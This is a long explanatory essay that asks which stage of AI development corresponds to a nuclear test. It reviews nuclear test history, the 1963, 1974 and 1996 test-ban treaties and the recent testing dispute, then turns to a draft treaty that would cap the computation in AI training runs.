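# Which stage of AI development is the analogue of a nuclear test

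## What a nuclear test does and how an AI model is made

In a nuclear test, a state explodes a nuclear device to learn from it rather than to use it in war. The United States carried out the first, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. There have been more than 2,000 tests, fewer than twelve of them in the past three decades, according to figures that Robert Floyd, the head of the international test-ban organization, gave the UN General Assembly (*UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, The Korea Times, 2026). States negotiated treaties to restrict tests in 1963 and 1974 and a treaty to ban them in 1996, but the 1996 treaty has never entered into force.

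Some proposals for controlling artificial intelligence are modeled on those treaties. They would impose a training cap, which forbids any single training run above a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). A training run is the computation that sets a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Engineers measure that computation in FLOP, and each FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation.

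AI development has no event that everybody recognises as the counterpart of a nuclear explosion. Developers carry out a large training run, evaluate the resulting model and release it to the public, and each of these steps has something in common with a nuclear test. Which step is chosen affects how a cap on training compares with a test ban. Test bans left states free to design warheads, produce plutonium and enriched uranium, and keep the bombs they already had. If the training run is the counterpart of the explosion, a training cap is about as modest in this respect. If the counterpart is evaluation or release, the training run corresponds to designing and building the bomb, and a cap restricts work that test bans allowed.

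### What a test does for the state that holds it

A nuclear test gives weapon designers knowledge that they cannot get, or cannot fully trust, from calculation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organization in Washington, reproduces the US Defense Department's list of the purposes of past American tests (NTI, 2023): understanding weapon physics, measuring how far the effects of an explosion reach, refining new designs, measuring yield (the energy released, in kilotons of TNT equivalent), examining faults in weapons already in service, and certifying the repairs. All but one of these purposes concern the device itself. Most of the effort went into new designs. *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (Fetter, 1992) explains that the United States gave nearly every new missile or bomber a custom warhead, and that each new warhead needed at least half a dozen tests. Fetter was arguing for a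 complete ban and thought most of those warheads unnecessary, but he did not dispute that new types need tests.

Proving that a weapon works is different from knowing how it works. Fetter distinguishes a warhead's reliability, which is how often it would perform as intended, from confidence, which is how reliable the people responsible for it believe it to be. Fetter notes that even if Iraq's scientists could have built a primitive bomb that they trusted without a test, the country's military leaders might not have taken their word for it.

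Foreign governments also draw conclusions from a test, and often the testing state wants them to. According to Fetter, the nuclear powers other than the United States carried out their first tests "as much to inform the world of their nuclear capability" as to check their designs. He also saw a drawback to this, because a government can ignore a rival's suspected bomb but may be unable to resist pressure at home to build its own after a visible explosion.

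The explosion has physical effects outside the test site, whatever its purpose. At the UN meeting that The Korea Times covered, Tina Cordova, who co-founded a group for people living downwind of Trinity, described cancer in every generation of her family since 1945 and said that nobody had warned them before or after. Her testimony cannot establish what caused any one illness, but radioactive material did leave the site. The National Security Archive, a documentation centre at George Washington University, describes fallout, including plutonium that had not fissioned, spreading to the north-east.

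Finally, others can detect a test from far away. An explosion sends waves through rock, water and air and may release radioactive particles. Floyd told Chernenko, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, that the international monitoring system will have 337 stations and laboratories and is more than 90 percent complete. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of this network, though a test that everybody missed would not appear in the record. A state can "decouple" a small explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock that reaches the surrounding rock. Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that American experimenters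 recently imitated such an explosion with conventional explosives in a tunnel, to get better at spotting tests that China allegedly conducts in secret, though China denies conducting any.

### The two bombs of 1945

America's wartime Manhattan Project produced two kinds of bomb and tested only one. A nuclear explosion needs a supercritical mass, which is enough fissile material packed closely enough for a chain reaction to grow. The gun-type bomb achieves this by firing one piece of uranium down a barrel into another. Implosion, a harder method, uses conventional explosives to squeeze a core from all sides at once.

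Los Alamos wanted to use the gun for plutonium too, but in April 1944 Emilio Segrè's team discovered that one isotope in the plutonium released stray neutrons. These would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. Implosion was fast enough to avoid the problem, but nobody had ever made it work.

By July 1945, Los Alamos trusted its simple bomb design but doubted its novel one, which relied on implosion. The Department of Energy's *The Trinity Test* gives two aims for the explosion: to confirm the implosion design and to gather data on nuclear explosions in general. Instruments were to measure the symmetry of the implosion and the energy released. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had bet ten dollars that the device would fail. It worked, with an official yield of 21 kilotons, about four times what most people at the laboratory had predicted.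 The physicist Enrico Fermi estimated 10 kilotons, about half the official figure, by watching how far the blast carried some slips of paper. So the builders' calculations had got something rather basic about the device wrong, and they learned this from the explosion.

There was also a military reason for a trial. *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* (Carr, 2020), a short article by a historian at Los Alamos, quotes the test director Kenneth Bainbridge as saying that nobody wanted the first attempt to take place over enemy territory, where a failure would have given Japan the plutonium.

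Little Boy, the gun-type bomb, was used in war without a test explosion. Carr points out that the laboratory had tested every component and had run experiments with the Dragon machine, which briefly brought uranium to the edge of an explosive reaction. Carr calls the result a mathematical certainty, which is a strong phrase for a kind of device that nobody had ever exploded. Another reason not to test was that there was only enough enriched uranium for one bomb, and a test would have used it up.

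The Department of Energy's *Gun-Type Design* adds that the success of the more complicated device at Trinity suggested that the simpler one, Little Boy, would work. That reassurance must have come late, since most of Little Boy had left for the Pacific on 14 July, two days before Trinity. The bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August.

Trinity and the bombing of Hiroshima each served only some of the functions of a test. Trinity supplied design knowledge and proof that the device worked, but it was secret, so it showed foreign governments nothing at the time. The bombing of Hiroshima, which was not a test, announced the weapon to the world.

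### Weapons built without a test

South Africa went further than the Manhattan Project and built a small arsenal without any acknowledged nuclear test. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) is the fullest technical account. Kelley was the only member of the 1993 international inspection team with clearance to examine the bomb designs. All the completed devices were gun types, partly because specialists widely agree that a gun-type bomb needs no nuclear test, and partly because the government wanted to be able to deny having the bomb, which a test would have made difficult.

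South Africa prepared for a nuclear test by drilling two shafts at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert, one of them 391 metres deep. Engineers planned a dry run for 1977 with a device that held no enriched uranium. A true test was to follow in 1978, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. A Soviet satellite detected the drilling, and the Soviet Union alerted the United States. The South African government ordered the site cleared overnight, but work on the bombs continued.

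Kelley counts one demonstration device, five complete weapons and one unfinished weapon in South Africa's programme. NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* counts six weapons and estimates that each held 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The designers expected each to yield 14 to 19 kilotons, but nobody measured the yield. A mechanical safety defect, which the South Africans found in a trial with a dummy weapon, delayed the programme from 1982 to 1988.

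South Africa kept a test in its plan for a political purpose. The government's strategy had three phases: keep the world uncertain about its nuclear capability, then tell the United States, then prove the capability with an underground explosion. In 1987 and 1988 the programme's managers had one of the Vastrap shafts made ready again so that a test would remain possible, but they never carried one out. A satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic in September 1979 that looked like a nuclear explosion, but Kelley doubts that South Africa had enough enriched uranium by then, and many analysts attribute the flash to Israel.

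Experts disagree about how far the lesson extends beyond gun-type bombs. Kelley treats a nuclear test as necessary for an implosion bomb. Fetter argues that computers, better nuclear data and non-nuclear experiments would let a competent state build any first-generation device and have high confidence in it without a nuclear test. He includes states that have only plutonium, which would have to build an implosion bomb. His examples are Sweden, which reportedly designed such a bomb in secret in the 1950s, and Israel, which reportedly has advanced weapons and no confirmed test. Both examples rest on press reports, and neither country has publicly shown that its design works.

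The two authors agree about simple weapons, which is enough to establish that a state can possess a nuclear weapon without having tested one. According to Fetter, many nations lack only the enriched uranium or plutonium to build one.

### The stages in the making of an AI model

An AI model, like a bomb, begins with a scarce physical input. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) are mostly sceptical of the nuclear comparison, but they accept that a large model requires advanced chips as a bomb requires fissile material, and that few actors have enough of them.

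Pre-training comes first. The developer has the model repeatedly predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The result is a single model with broad competence, including knowledge of facts, languages and programming, but it tends to continue a text and does not reliably follow instructions.

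The computation in a training run equals the number of chips times the FLOP each performs per second times the length of the run in seconds. If 50,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, together they perform 2 × 10¹⁹ per second, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days. At a rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, the run costs roughly $140 million. These figures are round assumptions that show the scale and don't describe any actual model. The cost leaves out salaries, failed runs and the many smaller experiments beforehand.

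Neighbours, utilities and anyone with satellite images can observe a data centre, because it is large and uses a lot of electricity, but they cannot tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Baker notes that uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

In post-training, the developer shapes the pre-trained model's skills and behaviour, partly by training it on examples of good answers. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as proving a theorem or repairing a program, and a score for each attempt determines how the weights change. Post-training once used a small fraction of the computation of pre-training, but with heavy use of reinforcement learning it can use nearly as much.

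A company can put one pre-trained model through post-training many times and get a series of better models from it, which complicates any rule based on a single run. When the tasks involve software tools, a model in post-training is already acting on computers. Only the company's staff, and perhaps the owner of the data centre, can see what happens.

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks given to a trained or partly trained model to find out what it can do. The tasks may be exam questions with known answers or long assignments such as breaking into a practice computer network. Evaluation does not change the model's weights. Most evaluations cost much less than training, from a few dollars of computing to large sums when specialists must design the tasks and judge the results. The company developing the model sees the scores, outside evaluators see them if the company gives them access,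 and the public sees whatever the company publishes. A low score is weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one, because evaluators with better instructions or tools may later get higher scores from the same model.

Developers evaluate a model throughout training, although lists of stages usually put evaluation afterward. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals and test each one, so they often have a fair idea of what a model can do before its training ends. Baker gives an example, without endorsing it, of a rule that would depend on this practice, under which the training of a large model must stop if its offensive cyber capabilities reach a certain level on an agreed benchmark. Under such a rule, evaluation and training could not be treated as successive events. A nuclear test has no equivalent to these repeated evaluations, since the explosion happens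 once and destroys the device.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without release. Employees may have it write code, analyse experiments or help build its successor. It needs no further training, so the company pays only for the chips that run the model. The company benefits from the work and learns a good deal informally about what the model can do. Outsiders usually learn of internal deployment only if the company tells them or something goes wrong.

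Release is the first deployment to people outside the company. It is public, and use can spread very quickly. Klyman and Piliero report that ChatGPT had a million users within days and 100 million within months. Releasing a finished model costs little, though serving many users takes a great many chips. A company that lets people use the model over the internet keeps the weights and can withdraw access. Klyman and Piliero argue that a company that publishes the weights for anyone to download can do very little afterwards to stop the model from spreading, and that others can cheaply remove its safeguards with some further training.

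A second bomb needs as much uranium as the first, but a second copy of a model needs only storage space. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Each copy still needs chips to run, so computing power limits how much work the copies can do at once. But the model has to be trained only once, and a thief who takes the file gets the trained model without paying for the training.

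### Limits on number and limits on kind

Arms-control rules set quantitative limits on how many weapons, or how much of an input, a party may hold, and qualitative limits on how weapons may be improved or what kinds may exist. The treaties between Washington and Moscow often combined the two, and Baker describes these treaties as limiting the "number and/or types" of ready-to-use weapons.

A ban on nuclear tests limits the types of warhead a state can develop but not the number it can make. Fetter wrote that nearly everyone agrees a comprehensive ban would prevent new types, and the dispute was over whether that would be a good thing. A state may still make warheads of a proven design, and Fetter proposed continuously remanufacturing old types to keep an arsenal reliable without tests.

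A training cap is harder to classify. It is quantitative in form because it sets a number of FLOP, but it applies to each run separately. By itself, it does not restrict how many chips a company owns, how many smaller runs it carries out or how many copies it makes of the resulting model. If larger runs produce more capable kinds of model, the cap works as a qualitative limit. This conclusion does not appear in the works cited above; it follows from applying the arms-control definitions to training caps.

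Three stages of AI development are candidates for the counterpart of a nuclear test. The first is the large training run, an expensive, bounded event that creates a new capability. The second is the capability evaluation, in which developers find out what a model can do. The third is release, when people outside the company first see the model at work and feel its effects.

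## The test-ban treaties of 1963, 1974 and 1996

The 1963 treaty limited where states could test nuclear weapons, the 1974 treaty limited how powerful underground tests could be, and the 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Negotiators had earlier tried to limit bomb production too. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the talks, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, the United States, Britain and France refused in the late 1950s to stop testing without progress on other measures, particularly an end to making fissile material for weapons. The United States and Britain dropped that condition in January 1959, and no test-ban treaty has revived it.

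### The 1963 treaty and the move underground

Fallout turned nuclear testing into a public issue. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen device at Bikini atoll. Its designers expected 8 megatons and got about 15, and dangerous fallout covered a far larger area than they had predicted. The fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and to the people of a nearby atoll. Radioactive rain from a Soviet test also fell on Japan. People feared that contamination would build up and cause genetic damage, and the UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on the subject.

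Governments could detect explosions in the air fairly easily, but underground explosions were harder to identify. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva proposed 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships. The experts also wanted on-site inspections, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Later American tests showed that the recommended techniques worked less well than the experts had believed. The three nuclear powers of the time stopped testing for almost three years while they negotiated, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later.

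The talks on a complete ban stalled over the number of inspections. The Soviet Union would allow no more than three a year on its territory. The United States insisted at first that science should determine the number, and eventually offered to accept seven. The two sides also disagreed about the size of the area that inspectors could search, who the inspectors would be and which seismic events would justify a visit. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, treats three and seven as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could tolerate. Inspections offered assurance but also an opportunity to spy. According to the State Department's history, new information about detection led the United States to move to seven, so technical knowledge played some part, but seismology could not have shown that seven inspections were enough and three were not.

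Negotiators reached the 1963 treaty by leaving underground tests out of the ban. In July of that year the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called for a ban confined to the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, where each side could check the other with its own instruments. He had rejected the same idea a year earlier. The delegations finished the text in ten days. It forbids test explosions "or any other nuclear explosion" in those places, because nobody could reliably tell a peaceful explosion from a weapon test. It allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country.

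The counts of later tests are based on the two governments' own lists. The American figures leave out 24 tests that the United States carried out jointly with Britain.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First test to the end of 1963 | 347 | 221 |
| 1964 to 1974 | 411 | 195 |
| 1975 to the last test | 272 | 299 |
| Total | 1,030 | 715 |

The United States carried out more tests in the eleven years after the 1963 treaty than in the eighteen before it, and the Soviet rate barely changed. Laboratories learned to lower a device down a shaft and record its explosion with instruments nearby. In practice the treaty ruled out very large explosions. The Soviet Union had set off a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961, while the largest American underground test, in 1971, yielded a little under five. The treaty also ended American, Soviet and British tests in the open air, as the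 public had most wanted. France and China, which had not signed, continued theirs until 1974 and 1980. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, according to Western estimates.

### The 1974 treaty and the 150-kiloton ceiling

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in July 1974, forbids the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons. It is the closest nuclear precedent in form for a ceiling on FLOP, because it allows underground tests but limits the size of each one.

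Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, described the negotiations from the Soviet side, where he represented the Foreign Ministry. The delegations finished the text in about three weeks but left the yield limit blank. The Soviet weapons ministry and the military wanted a sliding scale that allowed one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on. The diplomats thought this would need stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and they could not see how to defend a megaton test to the rest of the world. The American military wanted a limit of 600 kilotons. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, brought this down to 200 and then had Nixon propose 150 at the summit. Brezhnev agreed over his foreign minister's objections. Timerbaev did not witness this last part. He relied on a 1984 diary entry recording what a former deputy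 of Kissinger's had told him at a reception, but he considered the account fairly reliable.

If the story is right, the 150-kiloton limit came from bargaining, not from any property of warheads. The treaty also stopped only tests that neither side needed much any longer. Timerbaev wrote that by the early 1970s both had essentially completed their most powerful warheads, including those for missiles that carry several warheads each. Between 1969 and 1973 the United States had set off seven explosions above 150 kilotons and the Soviet Union eighteen.

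Civil engineering was a possible loophole. The Soviet Union was using nuclear explosions to dig canals, stimulate oil and gas fields and make storage caverns, and eventually carried out 124 such explosions. A device for digging a canal is hardly different from a weapon, so a government could have passed off a large weapon test as an excavation. In 1976 the two states therefore signed a companion treaty that put the same 150-kiloton limit on each peaceful explosion and let each side send observers to the other's largest ones.

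#### Reading yield from a seismic signal

Checking the ceiling meant estimating the yield of an explosion thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists measure the magnitude of the waves, *m*, and relate it to the yield *Y* in kilotons by a formula of this kind:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the site. According to a 1976 White House paper, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, the signal varies with the density of the rock, its water content and the depth of the water table. The hot rock far below Nevada also absorbs more of the signal than the colder rock below the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Seismologists have fitted values of about 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada and about 4.45 and 0.75 for Kazakhstan. With these values, a 150-kiloton test has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula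 to a legal Soviet test of that size would calculate roughly 470 kilotons and might well conclude that the Soviet Union had cheated.

The treaty's protocol was meant to prevent such mistakes. It required each side to supply the geology of its test areas and data from two past explosions in each area, with yields between 15 and 150 kilotons, so that the other side could calibrate its instruments. The governments also allowed for the fact that designers could not predict yields exactly. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a technical account of American testing, mentions an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be acceptable.

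Despite these arrangements, neither government ratified the treaty at first. In 1976 both announced that they would respect its limit anyway, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The historian Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that the treaty was stuck in the Senate during the Reagan administration amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 the two sides turned to more intrusive measurement, and each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site from close by. The scientists used a cable in a hole near the device. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with making ratification possible, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990 with new verification rules. This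 history fits Baker's general observation that the strongest nuclear verification systems all replaced weaker ones.

#### Whether warhead development slowed

The ceiling did little to slow warhead development. American tests fell from an average of about 32 a year in 1969–73 to about 18 in 1976–80, but the decline had started before the treaty. Soviet tests rose from an average of about 20 a year to about 26 over the same periods, including peaceful explosions.

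The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, describes the threshold as preventing tests of weapons beyond "the fractional-megaton range". It did limit tests, but the United States still deployed weapons with yields above the threshold. In 1983 it began to deploy the B83, a bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, and by 1990 it had added the W88, a missile warhead of about 475 kilotons. Designers tested such devices at reduced yield and calculated how they would perform at full yield. They could do this because they had already tested many larger devices and could check their calculations against the results.

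### The 1996 treaty and zero yield

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, forbids all nuclear explosions, anywhere and for any purpose. Its preamble describes an end to explosions as "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons" and "ending the development of advanced new types". The obligations that follow mention only explosions, so this language is a prediction about the ban's effects and does not prohibit development.

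The 1996 treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and the usual definition comes from the negotiations. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the negotiating parties all understood the term to mean any explosion with a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. In a chain reaction, each fission, or splitting of an atom, causes an average of *k* new fissions, so one fission leads to *kⁿ* fissions in the *n*th round. The reaction is subcritical and dies out if *k* is below 1, and it is supercritical and grows until the material flies apart if *k* is above 1. With *k* at 2, eighty rounds produce about 10²⁴ fissions, which release about as much energy as several kilotons of TNT.

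People call this the "zero yield" standard, which is slightly misleading because plutonium in a subcritical experiment does release a little fission energy. The standard bans any explosion with a supercritical reaction, even one that releases only as much nuclear energy as a few kilograms of TNT. Early in the talks the nuclear powers wanted exceptions for small explosions, but they disagreed about how small. The United States dropped its demand for an exception in August 1995.

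Countries may no longer all share this definition. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, which publishes *The CTBT at 30* (2026), maintains that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty interpret the ban this way. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control researcher at Middlebury College, told NPR that China and Russia may think the treaty allows small chain reactions. The disagreement is difficult to settle because the treaty itself does not include a definition.

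The treaty still allows a great deal of weapons work. A state may design warheads, simulate them on computers, and compress plutonium with chemical explosives, provided that the plutonium stays subcritical. It may also produce fissile material, build as many warheads as it likes, replace old ones and fly new missiles. The nuclear powers interpret the treaty as also permitting laser fusion, which heats tiny pellets of hydrogen to the temperatures found in a hydrogen bomb. India refused to sign partly because, as its ambassador Arundhati Ghose complained in 1996, the text banned only explosions and let the nuclear powers refine their weapons in laboratories. India conducted nuclear tests in 1998.

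### American warheads since 1992

The United States carried out its last nuclear test, named Divider, in Nevada in September 1992. Warheads deteriorate with age. Half of the tritium, the form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, decays about every twelve years. Plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal, and plastics and explosives degrade.

The laboratories replaced explosive tests with a programme called stockpile stewardship. Technicians dismantle some warheads of each type every year and look for faults. Engineers test the parts separately. At Los Alamos a machine called DARHT takes X-ray images of a full-size implosion in which another heavy metal replaces the plutonium. Since 1997 scientists have also carried out more than thirty subcritical experiments with real plutonium in tunnels in Nevada. They compare the results with simulations, which they also check against the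 records of the old tests. In December 2022 a laser at the National Ignition Facility in California produced a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser had delivered. The laboratory directors report every year on whether explosive tests need to resume, and so far they have not called for this.

The programme has also changed the weapons. Between 2008 and 2018 the United States refurbished the W76, the most numerous warhead on its submarines, with a fuze that adjusts the height of the explosion, making the warhead more likely to destroy a hardened missile silo. It then modified some W76s to produce a much lower yield and deployed them in late 2019. The B61-12 replaced several older versions of the same bomb and added a guided tail, so that a smaller explosion could destroy the same target. Some of these weapons gave the military new options, though all of them use nuclear explosives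 descended from tested designs.

### Whether the bans held back development

The strongest evidence that a test ban limits development is that the United States has not deployed a newly designed nuclear explosive since 1992. Between 1945 and 1992 it fielded dozens of warhead types, and Fetter estimated at least six tests for each. In the mid-2000s two laboratories competed to design a Reliable Replacement Warhead that could enter service without a test. Because confidence in a design depended on old test data, the ban limited how far the designers could depart from earlier work, and the government chose a design close to one that the winning laboratory had exploded years before.

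The test ban was only part of the reason the United States did not build more new types of warhead. The Cold War had ended, the military had fewer new missiles that needed warheads, and Congress stopped funding the replacement warhead in 2008. Nobody can say how many new types the United States would have built if tests had remained legal.

Test bans probably constrain states more if they have done fewer tests. China has acknowledged 45 tests, and the United States 1,054. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that secret explosions below 100 tons would help a state with safety and simple low-yield weapons. With explosions between 100 tons and a kiloton, it could improve its implosion designs and check compact warheads. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, suggested in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*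 (2026) that China might want lower-yield weapons for a limited war or new designs for hypersonic missiles. The specialists interviewed in Losey's *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (2025) opposed new American tests, which would give rivals an excuse to test and a chance to catch up.

China's arsenal has grown quickly during the moratorium. Tang (2026), in *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, reported the Pentagon's estimate that China had slightly over 600 warheads through 2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 had been slightly over 200. China's last acknowledged test was in 1996, so it tripled its arsenal without announcing a new test, and may quintuple it the same way.

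The preamble of the 1996 treaty was about half right. The moratorium has constrained qualitative improvement, especially for states with little test data and for designs far from those already tested. But governments have continued to improve accuracy, fuzes and missiles, and to produce more warheads.

### The dispute over testing since 2025

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had instructed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, the arms-control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) discussed what he might have meant. Russia had just announced tests of two delivery systems, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, which involve no nuclear explosion. The Pentagon regularly tests delivery systems, and the Department of Energy, which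 looks after the warheads, carries out subcritical experiments and component tests. So the United States was already doing nearly everything that "test" could mean, apart from setting off a nuclear explosion.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on 2 November that the plans involved "system tests" and what he called non-critical explosions. These check whether the other parts of a weapon compress the core into the right shape. A year later, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Türkiye Gazetesi, reported that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions.

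On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. He said that China had hidden it by decoupling, a way of muffling the seismic signal, and had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American tests.

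Seismic data have not resolved the question. In CTBTO (2026), Robert Floyd, head of the international test-ban organization, confirmed two very small events near the Chinese test site, twelve seconds apart. The organization's network reliably detects explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller, so Floyd could not say what had caused them. Liang reported that the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a pattern consistent with an explosion, but an earthquake could also have produced it. In an interview published by China's Foreign Ministry (2026), the country's ambassador in Vienna cited Floyd as having found nothing that looked like a nuclear test, but Floyd's later statement leaves the cause open.

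Decoupling makes the measurements harder to interpret. The National Academies report put the largest recorded reduction at a factor of 70, in a salt cavern, and expected factors of 20 to 40 in hard rock. At those factors, a 300-ton explosion in granite, the rock at the Chinese site, would look like one of 7.5 to 15 tons. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, carried out the tunnel experiment that Trevithick reported. It added tracers to the explosives and recorded the blast with many kinds of sensor. NNSA (2026) said the United States had "determined" that the Chinese test took place. The experiment provides no evidence about what happened in 2020, but it may help analysts identify the next suspicious signal.

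The accusation matters to the argument about development whether or not it is true. If China did test, it took a considerable diplomatic risk for a small explosion, which suggests that its designers needed something they could not get from computers. If it did not, it has carried out the fastest nuclear expansion of recent decades without breaking the ban.

Inspectors could have visited the site if the 1996 treaty were in force, but 44 named states must ratify it first and only 35 have. Chernenko lists those missing: the United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. In all, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia, with no legal power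 to carry out a real one.

International law generally expects a state that has signed a treaty to avoid defeating its purpose, even before ratification, and the American complaint against China relies on this expectation. But Washington has declared that it will not seek to ratify the 1996 treaty, so lawyers can argue about whether it is still bound. The older treaties still apply, so the United States and Russia may not test in the open air or above 150 kilotons. China has signed neither. An American test of 100 kilotons in a well-sealed shaft would break no treaty that is in force. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) quotes the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov as saying that Moscow would answer any such test with proportionate measures.

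## The training run as the test: a draft treaty with a ceiling on computation

The 150-kiloton ceiling of 1974 has a proposed counterpart in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would let developers train models but limit the size of each training run. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They think artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, could drive humanity extinct, and they want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers have learned to control it. A coalition of states led by the United States and China would enforce the agreement. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

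### What Article IV would forbid

Article IV forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires each state to impose this ceiling on everyone in its territory. Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of a model that exists when the agreement takes effect counts as post-training, so a developer could not use an old model as the starting point for a large new run. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had already published the weights of many of them, and a treaty cannot recall those files. The lower ceiling would limit how much people could improve these models, but people could still use them.

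Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission, while developers would not have to report smaller ones. A government would report each run in advance to a new international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, and submit the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. During the run the agency could ask for checkpoints, and at the end it could ask for the finished model. If the agency found worrying capabilities or behaviour, it could halt the run, or every run of the same class, until it judged that training could safely continue.

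The agency could also grant exemptions for work it considered safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exempted run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. The United States and China could each veto an exemption. The agency's director could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

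Developers already carry out training runs larger than the ceiling allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They set the ceiling low because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same computation.

### Computation as a stand-in for capability

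In their notes to the article, the drafters say they would prefer to limit training by what the trained model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They limit computation instead because people can define and count it. Evaluation after training would not solve the problem either, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements, because capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

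A numerical limit also prevents quarrels over the meaning of words, and the drafters point out that treaties often contain one. They cite three treaties that limited different things. The 1974 test-ban treaty limited an event, the underground explosion, rather than the warheads themselves. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The START treaty of 1991 limited the numbers of deployed warheads, missiles and bombers, and the drafters calculate that it required Washington and Moscow to phase out more than four thousand warheads each.

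Scher and colleagues cite the naval treaty and START only to show that states have accepted limits below what they already had. The 1974 treaty would also have been an example, since both sides had carried out larger tests than it allowed shortly before it.

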